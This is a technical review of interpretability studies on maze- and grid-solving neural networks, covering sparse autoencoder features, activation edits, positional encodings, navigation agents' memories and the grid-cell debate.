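Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's residual stream after the first layer. Each autoencoder has 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in the activation. On average, 28.4 features were active at once for Stan and 20.9 for Terry.

Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction left the average error per token unchanged, at 6.35 for Stan and 8.18 for Terry. This check is more informative for Stan, because replacing the activations with zeros raised Stan's error to 8.61 but Terry's only to 8.52. Terry's error would therefore differ little between a good reconstruction and a mediocre one.

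To find the features for a connection, the researchers first compared mazes with and without it. This worked for some connections but not others. Adding a connection can also change the solution path, which changes other features, and the relevant features did not all change by the same amount.

They then trained a decision tree for each connection. A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain value. Each tree received the feature values at a semicolon and predicted whether the connection just before it was the one the tree was trained to detect. The training data contained 10,000 examples per connection, half with the connection and half without. The tests in an accurate tree show which features carry information about the connection.

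In Terry, one feature was almost enough to identify the connection (4,4)–(4,5). Its activation peaked at about 4.7, on semicolons that followed the connection. Stan's tree used two features. One was specific to the connection and reached 12.0, whichever cell was listed first. The other, feature 1422, reached only 1.5 and appeared in the trees for all of Stan's connections; Spies and colleagues call it a generic semicolon feature. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same two-part code, so the result does not depend on one run of the autoencoder, though it could still depend on the one training run that produced Stan.

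Most features in both autoencoders do not represent a connection. The most common kind is active on many tokens and is hard to interpret. "One feature per connection" therefore describes the features that the trees selected, not all of Terry's code.

The researchers also checked that the features come from the heads that gather the cells. At a connection's semicolon, they replaced one head's output with its average over 500 examples without that connection, and measured how much the connection's feature changed. In Stan, replacing a head's output had the largest effect on features for the parts of the maze that the head attends to most. Replacing the outputs of Terry's heads also changed the features, but without a clear pattern, even though Terry's features are tidier than Stan's.

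### Why Stan might need a second feature

Spies and colleagues speculate that the two-part code arises because Stan imperfectly separates positional information from its representation of the maze. This is plausible, because Stan's residual stream at index 44 contains the position vector for 44 as well as the two cells, whereas Terry's contains no such vector, but they did not test it. The label "semicolon feature" may also be too simple. If all of a tree's examples come from semicolons, the tree can't use a feature that is equally active at every semicolon, so feature 1422 must vary in a way that helps identify connections. Spies and colleagues note that its activations have no obvious trend.

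Because the lists are shuffled, the same connection appears at different indices in different mazes, which makes it easy to test whether feature 1422 reflects position. If it does, its activation should change with the semicolon's index while the connection stays the same.

They also use the two-part code to explain the earlier failures, since an edit along a probe's single direction would disturb the shared feature too. This argument is incomplete because any fixed mixture of two directions is itself a single direction, and Stan's heads appear to write such a mixture. When Spies and colleagues compared the heads' output with the autoencoder's features, the best match was the specific feature minus 0.6 times the shared one. Editing along that direction should imitate what the heads do when the connection is present, so the two-part code can explain the failures only if the probes found the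 wrong mixture.

Where the edit is made may also matter. The probes in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* read activations at the marker that opens the path, while the autoencoder features come from the semicolons. A probe could decode the walls at the marker even if the network looks up connections at the semicolons.

A later experiment counts against the idea that learned encodings generally prevent edits along a single direction. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a GPT-2-style network that also has learned position vectors, which Vafa and others had trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. For each intersection, they computed a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. They used these directions to move the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, then checked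 whether the network's next move would reach the destination from there. It did so in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

One success per intersection is a lenient standard, and the edit changes the taxi's location rather than a connection. Still, the same method would be simple to apply to Stan. A researcher could average the activations at semicolons that follow (4,4)–(4,5), subtract the average at other semicolons, and add the difference to Stan's activations on a maze without this connection. If Stan then used the new passage, the explanation based on two features would be much weaker.

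### Adding a connection

In one example, Spies and colleagues added a passage between (1,2) and (1,3) to Terry's representation of a maze by activating feature 250, which the decision trees had identified as the feature for this connection. The maze had no such passage, so its list had no semicolon for it, and the researchers activated the feature at every semicolon instead. They set it to the highest value they had observed in a small sample of data, converted the features back into activations, and had Terry generate the path. Terry then behaved as though the passage existed. When they used the reconstruction without the edit, Terry generated its usual path.

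They repeated this for 200 mazes per connection and scored only mazes that the network had solved before the edit. For Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases. The study's text gives no percentage for Terry, only the general result that adding connections worked better than removing them.

The 35% success rate is notable because the edit activated only half of Stan's code. The researchers raised the connection's specific feature at semicolons that belonged to other connections. The shared feature may already have been active there, which would explain why the edit ever worked. But each semicolon then carried the specific features of two connections, which never happened in Stan's training, and this may be why most attempts failed.

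How to interpret the 35% also depends on whether the new passage shortens the route. If it does, a network that uses the edit should produce one particular path, which random damage to the activations would rarely produce. If the shortest route stays the same, even a network that ignores the edit gives the right answer. Separately scoring the mazes where the route should change would remove this ambiguity.

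The edits were mostly less effective when the researchers set every added feature to 10 instead of using values they had observed. A value of 10 is more than twice the natural maximum of Terry's feature for (4,4)–(4,5), but it is below the maximum of 12.0 for Stan's. A uniform value therefore leaves some features too weak and pushes others outside their normal range, the risk that Grant and colleagues describe.

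### Why removal failed in Stan

In a maze without loops, closing a passage on the only route to the target leaves no correct path to score, so the removal test used mazes with an additional connection. The researchers set that connection's feature to zero at every semicolon, and the network should have written the path for the maze without it.

All of these tests failed for Stan because the additional connection made the list longer than any in its training data. Stan could not solve mazes with lists that long even without the edit, so the result is no evidence about whether Stan uses the features that the researchers removed.

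This leaves only Terry as evidence that adding a connection works better than removing one. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. But the two edits were not equally strong. In a full 5×5 maze, adding a connection activates its feature at 24 semicolons, whereas a real connection normally activates it at one. Removing a connection turns off the feature at that one semicolon but leaves the names of both cells in the list, where later layers could still attend to them. A fairer comparison would add the feature at a single semicolon and, in the removal test, also block attention to the two cell tokens.

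### Mazes that Stan can represent but not read

Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when researchers added it to the model's activations, but it failed when the connection was included in a longer input. Adding a connection to the input takes four tokens, which shift the start, target and path to higher indices. Editing the activations adds no tokens, so the indices stay the same. Spies and colleagues conclude that Stan's learned positional encoding caused the failure, and that its ability to solve mazes generalizes at least partly when token positions don't shift.

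Stan's table has 512 position vectors, more than enough for the 192 tokens that list the connections in a full 7×7 maze. But training shapes each vector only for the kinds of token that occur at its position. In a 5×5 maze, index 104 comes after the list of connections, among the tokens for the start, target and path, while in a full 6×6 maze it is still inside the list and holds a semicolon.

The consequences show in Stan's attention, which changes at about index 100, just after the point where a 5×5 list ends. Before the change, the three heads attend one and three places back from each semicolon. After it, they attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection. A clean shift would lose only the last connection in the list, because the first semicolon after the shift would repeat the connection before it and each later one would hold its predecessor's connection.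 The complete failure on longer lists must therefore have other causes too, perhaps in later layers that also depend on the position vectors.

A direct test would add the extra connection to the list but give its four tokens the position vectors of an earlier connection, so the rest of the input keeps its usual indices. If Stan solved these mazes, the indices would be the problem. If it still failed, the number of connections would matter too.

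The taxi network has a similar gap between what it represents and how it handles unfamiliar inputs. Its training rides began nine moves from the destination. When Vafa and others tested it on pairs of places typically 32 moves apart, 8.5% of the rides included an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues could still decode the correct intersection from the activations 99% of the time. They found that on long rides the signal for the taxi's true position weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. When a wrong intersection had become the most active, strengthening the true signal cut the probability of an illegal move by 56%. Here too, editing the activations supplies something the network fails to derive from its input, although Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to overlapping features, not to the positional encoding.

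### How much of the contrast comes from the encoding

The claim that positional encoding determines the form of the code is based on only one network of each kind. Stan and Terry also differ in the number and width of their heads, and either difference could affect how neatly the first layer combines two cells. Each was the most accurate network in its group, so they may not be typical.

The autoencoders may have favoured Terry, because Spies and colleagues chose the training settings for both by trying out different values on Terry. Terry's autoencoder had less than half the reconstruction error of Stan's (2.87 × 10⁻⁴ against 6.35 × 10⁻⁴). Stan's two-part code appeared with a second autoencoder, but different settings might have merged the two features or split them further.

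The result for longer inputs has broader support. The researchers tested every transformer from their wider set on mazes with more connections than the training mazes, and only rotary models could solve any of them. Some rotary models may also have failed, and the models differed in other settings too.

### Later work and a controlled replication

No independent replication of the comparison appears to have been published by October 2026. Spies and colleagues presented the study as a poster at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In their revised version of March 2025, they promise to release code and data upon publication. Li and colleagues cited the study in 2026 as showing that transformers build causal world models of mazes, but they did not repeat the experiments.

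Research on other puzzle solvers suggests that Terry's clean encoding is not typical. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained an autoencoder, also with 2,048 features, on a recurrent network that solves Sudoku, and looked for features that indicate a repeated digit in a cell's row, column or box. For most of the leading features, the correlation with the best target was only 1.0 to 1.3 times the correlation with the second, so the autoencoder did not separate the constraints. The comparison with Terry is loose, because one wrong digit often breaks several Sudoku rules, while each semicolon in a maze belongs to exactly one connection.

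A controlled replication would train several networks for each combination of encoding and number of heads (four or eight). Each network would need its own autoencoder, with settings tuned for that network. If the shared feature appears in the networks with a learned encoding whatever the number of heads, the encoding is the likely cause. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) illustrates such a design by testing five independently trained copies of a different maze solver on the same 1,000 mazes in every condition. It also includes a useful control for attention. Limiting one part of the network to each cell's true neighbours left 93.8% of cells correct, compared with 84.6% when it was limited to the same number of random cells.

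*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with random baselines, including on how precisely they can edit a model's behaviour. The maze experiment needs a similar control, in which a researcher repeats the edits with features from a random baseline. If these features changed the paths just as reliably, the success of the original edits would be little evidence that the autoencoder had found the network's own features.

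Two more kinds of network would help explain the differences between Stan and Terry. The first has no positional encoding. If the shared feature comes from position vectors in the residual stream, this network should lack it, as Terry does. The second has a learned encoding but starts each training maze at a random index, so that every position vector is used for semicolons, cells and path tokens. If this network solved longer mazes, Stan's failure would be due to indices that its training had not prepared it for, and a simple change to the training data could let a learned encoding generalize to longer lists.

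## Convolutional and recurrent networks that navigate mazes

Stan had difficulty with longer mazes at least partly because of its table of position vectors, which convolutional and recurrent networks don't have. A convolutional network can represent an object's position by which slot has a high activation, and padding at the border helps distinguish the slots. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of activations from each step to the next as memory. It can use this memory to keep a running estimate of its position.

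### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a convolutional network that another group trained by reinforcement learning. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It receives a picture of a maze and chooses the agent's next move. During training, it was rewarded when the agent reached a piece of cheese, rather than being given the correct moves.

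During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels in which the high activations move with the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

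The gap between 40% and 11% is evidence that the network uses the cheese's location in these channels. The 40% does not measure how often the agent was successfully redirected, because the new location may call for the same move, and the agent often ignores the cheese anyway. The channels also carry other information. In a separate test on 30 mazes, replacing them changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and 0.88% when it matched, so most of the effect did not depend on the location. For 11 random channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

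A more direct edit set one activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this over all target squares, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path:

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ)^(1/n)

where πᵢ is the probability of the i-th correct move. On 13×13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. These figures are not success rates either. With a probability of 0.647 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move path without a wrong turn only 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. It might still arrive after a detour, which P does not count.

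Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network has sources for the cheese's location besides the 11 channels. The agent was also harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the edits compete with its learned tendency to go to that corner.

Mini and colleagues also computed the difference between the activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In their examples, a difference computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place. We would expect this if the difference mostly records a location.

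### Several goals in shared channels

A later study used Heist, a game in which the agent collects up to three keys, in a fixed order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers, then placed one object at a time at the end of a T-shaped maze and replayed the same walk for each. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to every key and to the gem, at different levels. Over the walk, the average activations for different objects rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another. Only the first layer had channels that detected particular objects.

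In these later layers, location appears in regions of negative activation. One channel was strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activation around it rose to nearly zero, and the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over the game. The researchers call this spatial gating.

The test used a cross-shaped maze with an object in each of the four arms and no locks. When the activations over three regions were set to zero, the agent always went to the remaining one. It still avoided the zeroed regions after the objects were moved between the arms, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, but zeroing a region may also erase the open passage from the network's activations, which would give the agent a different reason to avoid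 the arm. Editing only the far end of each arm would help separate the two explanations.

Adding the same number to every activation in a layer also changed the agent's choice. Without an edit, it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. With 4.8 added, it took the green key in 94%, and with 5.8 subtracted, it took the red key in 52%. A uniform shift contains no information about where the keys are, so the network must still have found the new target from the rest of its activations.

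Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers showed the same sharing, with no separate features for the different keys, which makes it less likely that the researchers had merely missed a set of specialised directions. This network may have reused its channels because it had several goals, or because it was much shallower than the cheese-seeking network.

### Adding up movements

The networks in both mazes receive a picture of the whole maze at every step. An agent without such a view can still keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Suppose it starts at row 2, column 1, and makes four moves:

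| Move | Change in (row, column) | New position |
|---|---|---|
| up | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| right | (0, +1) | (1, 2) |
| right | (0, +1) | (1, 3) |
| down | (+1, 0) | (2, 3) |

The changes add up to (0, +2), the same as two moves to the right. An agent that has made this detour can return by moving left twice, through a cell it has never visited, if no wall is in the way. As in the random-walk network, the sum gives only a relative position. The agent also has to leave out any move that a wall blocked. A mistake at one step shifts every later estimate until the agent uses a landmark to correct it.

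### Blind agents that remember a house

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained recurrent networks to guide blind agents to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, the network received the target's coordinates and the agent's position and heading relative to the start. A sensor thus did the path integration, and the network had to discover where the walls were.

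The agents were tested in houses that were not in the training data. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled, with failures counted as zero. An agent that walks 16 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 62.5%.

| Agent | Reached the target | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind network | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Fixed wall-following rule, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
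| Network with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agents mostly followed walls, and they needed a long memory to do well. When Wijmans and colleagues let the network use only its latest observation, it almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. A linear probe on the memory also predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision, although the agent has no collision sensor. The 50% baseline they compare this with is too low if one outcome is more common than the other.

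To find out what the memory contains, the researchers waited until an agent had reached its target, then gave its final memory to a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. This agent cut out loops that the first had made and sometimes crossed parts of the house that the first had not visited. The memory was equally useful for the return journey.

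The rise of 22 points overstates what the transplant contributed. Second agents that received the real memory were only 13 points more efficient than those that received an empty one, or one that an untrained network produced on the same walk. Part of the rest of the 22-point rise occurs because the researchers could test second agents only on journeys that the first had completed. Leaving out the first agent's failures would by itself raise its score from 62.9% to about 66%.

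The transplant is also closer to a probe than to the swaps described earlier, because Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agents to use the memories they received. The gain shows that the memory contains useful information about the house, but not that the first agent uses the same information in the same way. The first agent performs worse with a shorter memory, which is better evidence that it relies on what it has stored.

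They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The plans overlapped the true floor by 32.5% on average, measured as the area they shared divided by the total area covered by either. Memories from an untrained network gave 12.5%. The plans often included a second wall parallel to the one the agent had followed. The blind agent had not touched that wall, so the floor-plan network must have added it based on its training on other houses.

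The result was mixed for agents with a depth camera. Memories from an untrained network scored slightly higher than those from a trained one on the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but lower on the average accuracy for open and blocked areas (53.1% against 61.8%). One possible explanation is that an agent that can see the next wall does not need to store it.

In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues did require path integration. They trained a second set of agents that received a transplanted memory but no position readings, so the agents had to work out their progress from their own actions. These agents often completed journeys of up to 5 metres but did worse on longer ones.

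### The route ahead

A network may also represent where the agent is going. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, trained recurrent agents to reach an unmarked target in a corridor at the top of a square arena. The agents could enter the corridor by a long route or, in some episodes, through a gap in the middle of its wall. In the other episodes, a pink wall filled the gap. Each network's memory held 64 numbers.

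Liu and Borisyuk compared the memory at moments before the agent entered the corridor, in one group for journeys that went on to use the shortcut and in another for journeys by the long route. They paired the activations of the two groups so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible, then divided by the number of pairs N and by D, the largest distance between any two activations:

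W = (total distance) / (N · D)

The groups moved further apart during training, and the separation was larger in agents that used the shortcut more often. The trend remained when the analysis included only episodes with the gap open. Without that restriction, the pink wall could account for the trend, because a trained agent takes the long route mainly when it sees that wall.

Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the network encodes the planned route rather than the agent's current location, but their evidence does not establish this. Many individual memory entries responded consistently to particular parts of the arena, a pattern that developed early in training. The study also did not measure how accurately location and route could each be decoded from the same activations, which is necessary to compare them.

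This separation may not represent a planned route. In their strictest control, Liu and Borisyuk fed every network the same journeys, copied from one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time. The separation still grew with training, so changes in behaviour can't explain all of it. However, the networks were not choosing these moves, and the two groups of journeys could differ in heading, view and exact location before they reached the corridor. Trained networks might just distinguish such situations better. A better test would be whether a probe can predict the eventual route when location and heading are the same. Swapping the route information between two such moments would show whether it determines the agent's next turn.

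### The dispute over grid-like units

Some researchers have looked in recurrent networks for the activity pattern of grid cells, which are neurons found in the brains of rats and other mammals. Each grid cell is active when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a triangular lattice. Neuroscientists have long suspected that grid cells help with path integration.

In 2018, two groups reported grid-like activity in networks trained for path integration, which means tracking position by adding up movements. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained networks to report location from velocity. Banino and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds near one location, and of head-direction cells. They then built the network into an agent and found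 that its grid-like code helped the agent navigate. The two results suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to path integration.

Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained networks with many settings and found that most learned to integrate movement but few developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the locations the networks were trained to output.

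The form of the output can matter because a lattice is a sum of waves. Suppose each simulated place cell is excited near its preferred location and inhibited in a ring around it. That shape favours waves of one particular length, whereas a plain bump does not. Three waves of equal length, with directions 60° apart, add up to

g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

where x is the location and each k sets a wave's direction and length. The peaks of g form a triangular lattice. A network trained to output such place cells could therefore develop a lattice because of the shape of its targets, while another network integrates movement equally well without one.

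Sorscher and colleagues, who had proposed a theory of this kind in 2019, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argue that the theory specifies the conditions for grid-like units, including the form of the targets and a requirement that activations not be negative. They therefore count networks that violate the conditions and lack grids as confirming the theory. Neither side claims that training a network to integrate movement always produces grids. They disagree about whether the extra conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or choices that build in the result.

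For reading position from a network, the objection matters more than the reply. If most networks can track position without a lattice, a missing lattice is no evidence that position is missing. Even when a lattice is present, the network may not use it. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells* (2023), a study of virtual agents, supports this last point. Removing units from a trained network showed that path integration depended on units with striped patterns, not on the most grid-like ones.

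### A rotary encoding that follows movement

Recurrent networks integrate movement one step at a time, which makes them slow to train on long sequences. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2026), in *MapFormer*, give a transformer the same ability by changing its rotary encoding. Instead of turning queries and keys by a fixed angle per token, MapFormer computes each turn from the token itself and adds up the turns so far:

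θₜ = ω · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)

Here Δₛ is the contribution of token s, and ω is a trained speed. Each rotation plane has its own speed and contributions. If every Δ is 1, the formula gives ordinary rotary encoding. Because the total is only a sum, a computer can calculate it for all tokens in parallel.

The four moves in the table above take eight tokens if an observation follows each move. In this example, a step down adds 30° in one plane, a step right adds 30° in another, opposite steps subtract the same amounts, and observations add nothing. After up, right, right and down, the first plane is back at 0° and the second has turned by 60°. Two moves to the right, each followed by an observation, give the same angles but take only four tokens, so ordinary rotary encoding would treat the two walks differently.

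The attention score now depends on θⱼ − θᵢ, the displacement between two places on the walk, rather than on the number of tokens between them. When the agent returns to a cell, the rotations since its last visit cancel, so the current query aligns with the key stored on that visit and attention can retrieve what the agent observed then.

Rambaud and colleagues tested this on random walks over grids. The input alternated between moves and observations, and whenever the walk returned to a cell, the network had to predict what was there. Training used sequences of length 128 on grids 64 cells wide. The tests also included shorter sequences on smaller grids (64 and 32) and longer ones on larger grids (256 and 128):

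| Model | As in training | Shorter, smaller grid | Longer, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, 4 layers | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| TAPE, 4 layers | 58% | 36% | 28% |
| CoPE, 4 layers | 67% | 73% | 57% |
| MapFormer, rotated queries and keys, 1 layer | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| MapFormer, position only, 1 layer | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The position-only version rotates a separate trained vector and attends by comparing the results, without comparing the tokens' contents. The TAPE and CoPE encodings also depend on the input. CoPE counts tokens with a gate that can skip some of them but can never subtract, so a step right followed by a step left counts as two steps instead of none. One task, copying a sequence while leaving out blanks, requires only skipping. CoPE and both full versions of MapFormer scored 100% on it at all lengths, while the rotary model fell from 100% to 22% when the number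 of blanks doubled.

MapFormer received no labels showing which tokens were moves. After training, observations produced turns close to zero, and opposite moves produced opposite turns. Accuracy became perfect when this pattern appeared during training. The model did not learn separate directions for vertical and horizontal moves, so its code is less tidy than the example with two planes.

These results show that building the right operation into the encoding helps, but not that ordinary transformers cannot integrate movement. Baumgartner and colleagues trained a network on random walks that learned to do so with a standard learned encoding, though it had 12 layers and the grid had only 16 cells. The grids in the MapFormer tests also had no walls. In a maze, a blocked move should produce no rotation, so the network would have to learn from its input that the move had failed. Because the running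 sum goes from the first token to the last, the method as it stands does not apply to images or other inputs without a natural order.

### Larger mazes, different mazes

A recurrent network can also take a picture of a maze, apply the same block of layers repeatedly, and output a picture of the path, without following an agent through the maze. Because the block is the same at every iteration, the network can run for more iterations on a larger maze. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) tested two such networks from earlier work, DT-Net and PI-Net, each with 0.78 million parameters. The training mazes were 9×9, had no loops, and always began at a dead end.

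DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99 with 3,000 iterations. PI-Net solved nearly all of the smaller mazes, but its accuracy fell beyond 59×59.

Other changes reduced accuracy more. When the start could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew but rose with the number of open neighbours at the start. Adding loops lowered accuracy sharply for both networks, and running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not help.

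DT-Net's behaviour resembles dead-end filling, a simple method that fills in every open cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the target. This creates new dead ends, so the method repeats the step until none are left. A side passage three cells long takes three rounds to disappear. In a maze without loops, only the path from start to target remains.

Dead-end filling needs no coordinates, because the rule for each cell depends only on its neighbours and on whether it is the start or the target. A network that applies this rule at every cell could solve a maze of any size given enough iterations, since it would have no position code that could fail on larger mazes. The method also predicts the failure with loops. No cell on a loop is a dead end, so the loop is never filled in, and DT-Net's outputs do retain loops. Across 143,000 test mazes with various sizes and numbers of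 loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time.

However, DT-Net often fails when the start has several neighbours, which makes no difference to dead-end filling. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in these errors, which ranged from one or two wrong pixels to large missing parts of the path, and they conclude that DT-Net has learned the method only approximately. Like the agent that heads for the top-right corner, DT-Net came to depend on a regular feature of its training mazes, and tests that changed only the size of the maze could not reveal this.

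Retraining the networks on more varied mazes, even when only a small share had loops, greatly improved their performance on mazes with loops but did not help them handle larger mazes.

The repeated block also makes probing harder. PI-Net's activations consistently settled at a fixed point, but DT-Net's sometimes alternated between two points, or between two closed curves, even after 3,000 iterations, when the output showed the correct path. A probe trained on DT-Net's activations after an even number of iterations might therefore fail after an odd number, even though the network's answer is the same.

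## How the choice of encoding changes accuracy on mazes and grids

DT-Net could solve mazes far larger than those in its training because filling in dead ends requires no coordinates. Transformers, however, usually need a positional code when they work on a grid, and their accuracy can depend heavily on which one they use. This effect is hard to measure because only a few studies change just the encoding. Most studies that introduce a new encoding also change how the network receives the grid or add other components.

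### Eight encodings on one puzzle

Ito and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, using their sudoku-like 4×4 puzzles, called Latin squares. The easiest puzzles require looking at one row or column, and the hardest require combining three. The transformer had four layers, one attention head and, in all but one condition, no causal mask. They trained it on 8,000 puzzles and tested it on puzzles that differed strongly from all of these, using 15 random seeds for each encoding. They also trained versions with weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step.

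| Encoding | Test accuracy | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sinusoids for row and column | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Learned, small starting values | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| Relative (trained vectors for offsets) | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Random, untrained | 88.8% | 98.7% |
| Rotary, by sequence index | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Fixed sinusoids for sequence index | 78.1% | 87.2% |
| None | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| None, with a causal mask | 31.4% | 35.2% |

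All six networks with an encoding solved nearly every training puzzle, so the encodings differ in how well the solution carries over to new puzzles. The two sinusoidal encodings use the same kind of formula, but the two-dimensional one scored almost 20 points higher, which is the most direct evidence that two-dimensional coordinates help. The gap between the best two encodings is not statistically significant (p = 0.35), so a learned table can do about as well as the true coordinates on this task, even though nothing in its design specifies that the grid is four cells wide.

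On this puzzle, random codes did better than one-dimensional sinusoids for the sequence index. Random codes identify the 16 cells but contain no information about which ones are close. The sinusoids are misleading about closeness because they make the end of one row similar to the start of the next.

The grid's shape may also explain part of rotary encoding's difficulty. In a grid four cells wide, two cells whose indices differ by 4, 8 or 12 always share a column. Smaller offsets are ambiguous:

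| Offset between indices | Pairs of cells | Pairs in the same row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 |

A head that scores tokens by their offset can thus pick out a column directly, but not a row. If this matters, rotary networks should make more mistakes on puzzles whose solution depends on a row than on ones that depend on a column. This ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the relative encoding shares it and scored 92.0%.

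Weight decay raised the rotary network's accuracy by 15 points, so its 80.5% reflects the training settings as well as the encoding. Random codes also moved ahead of relative ones in the ranking. Researchers who tune training for one encoding and then substitute another could easily mistake poor tuning for a poor encoding. Ito and colleagues did not test a two-dimensional rotary encoding, so their results do not show whether rotation itself is a disadvantage on grids.

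Without an encoding or a mask, the network did only slightly better than guessing among the four symbols. Surprisingly, the causal mask did not help, although it was enough for Haviv and colleagues' language models. With weight decay, the masked network solved 99.9% of its training puzzles but only 35.2% of new ones. It could evidently tell the training puzzles apart but did not learn the rule. One possible reason is that the grid contains only a few kinds of token, so averages over earlier tokens are a poor guide to the index. The mask also prevents each cell from using information from later cells, which the puzzle often requires.

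### Starting values and the learned layout

The learned encoding's 95.6% depended on how the researchers initialised its table. They drew the starting values from a normal distribution with mean zero and varied its spread, σ, from 0.1 to 2.0. The best value without weight decay was 0.2, which the first table uses. Other values gave the following results:

| σ | Test accuracy | With weight decay |
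|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| 1.0 (the usual default) | 89.4% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 | 61.6% | 98.5% |
| 2.0 | 37.7% | 58.6% |

Accuracy on the training puzzles was close to 100% throughout. Ito and colleagues explain the drop with a theory about how networks learn. With large starting values, a network can fit its training data while its internal vectors hardly change, so they stay close to random. With small starting values, it has to build up a structure, which tends to reflect that of the task.

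This is plausible because each position vector has 160 entries, so at σ = 2 it has a length of about 25, and two random vectors are about 36 apart. At σ = 0.2 they are only 3.6 apart, and much smaller changes can rearrange them. But a lack of order can't fully explain an accuracy of 37.7%, since the untrained random codes reached 88.8%. The network adds position vectors to symbol vectors, so long position vectors might also obscure the symbols.

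Very small values of σ caused a different problem. At σ = 0.01, accuracy was 58.8% with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, but 88.5% with plain gradient descent. Weight decay is the simpler remedy for most purposes, because it kept accuracy at 98% or higher for every value of σ up to 1.6.

Ito and colleagues then checked whether the learned vectors had come to resemble the true grid. They couldn't compare the tables entry by entry, because a learned table can store the same layout along different directions. They therefore looked for the rotation (or reflection) Q that brings the learned table L as close as possible to the table G of two-dimensional sinusoids:

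distance = min ‖LQ − G‖, where QᵀQ = I

This alignment, called orthogonal Procrustes, preserves all lengths and angles within L, so it can't create a grid where there is none. Across the 20 values of σ, smaller distances went with higher test accuracy (rank correlation −0.98).

The researchers changed σ, which could affect the layout and the accuracy separately, so this correlation does not show that the layout changes accuracy. The distance measure also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which rotation does not change. The sinusoidal vectors have a length of about 9, so a learned vector that starts with a length of 25 and changes little will be at least 16 away from its counterpart, however the cells are arranged. The distance could therefore vary with σ even if the layout did not matter.

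A second comparison avoids this problem. The more accurate learned models had attention weights more similar to those of the model with true coordinates (correlation 0.96). But the model with one-dimensional sinusoids had the most similar weights of all and still generalized poorly, so similar attention is evidently not enough for good accuracy.

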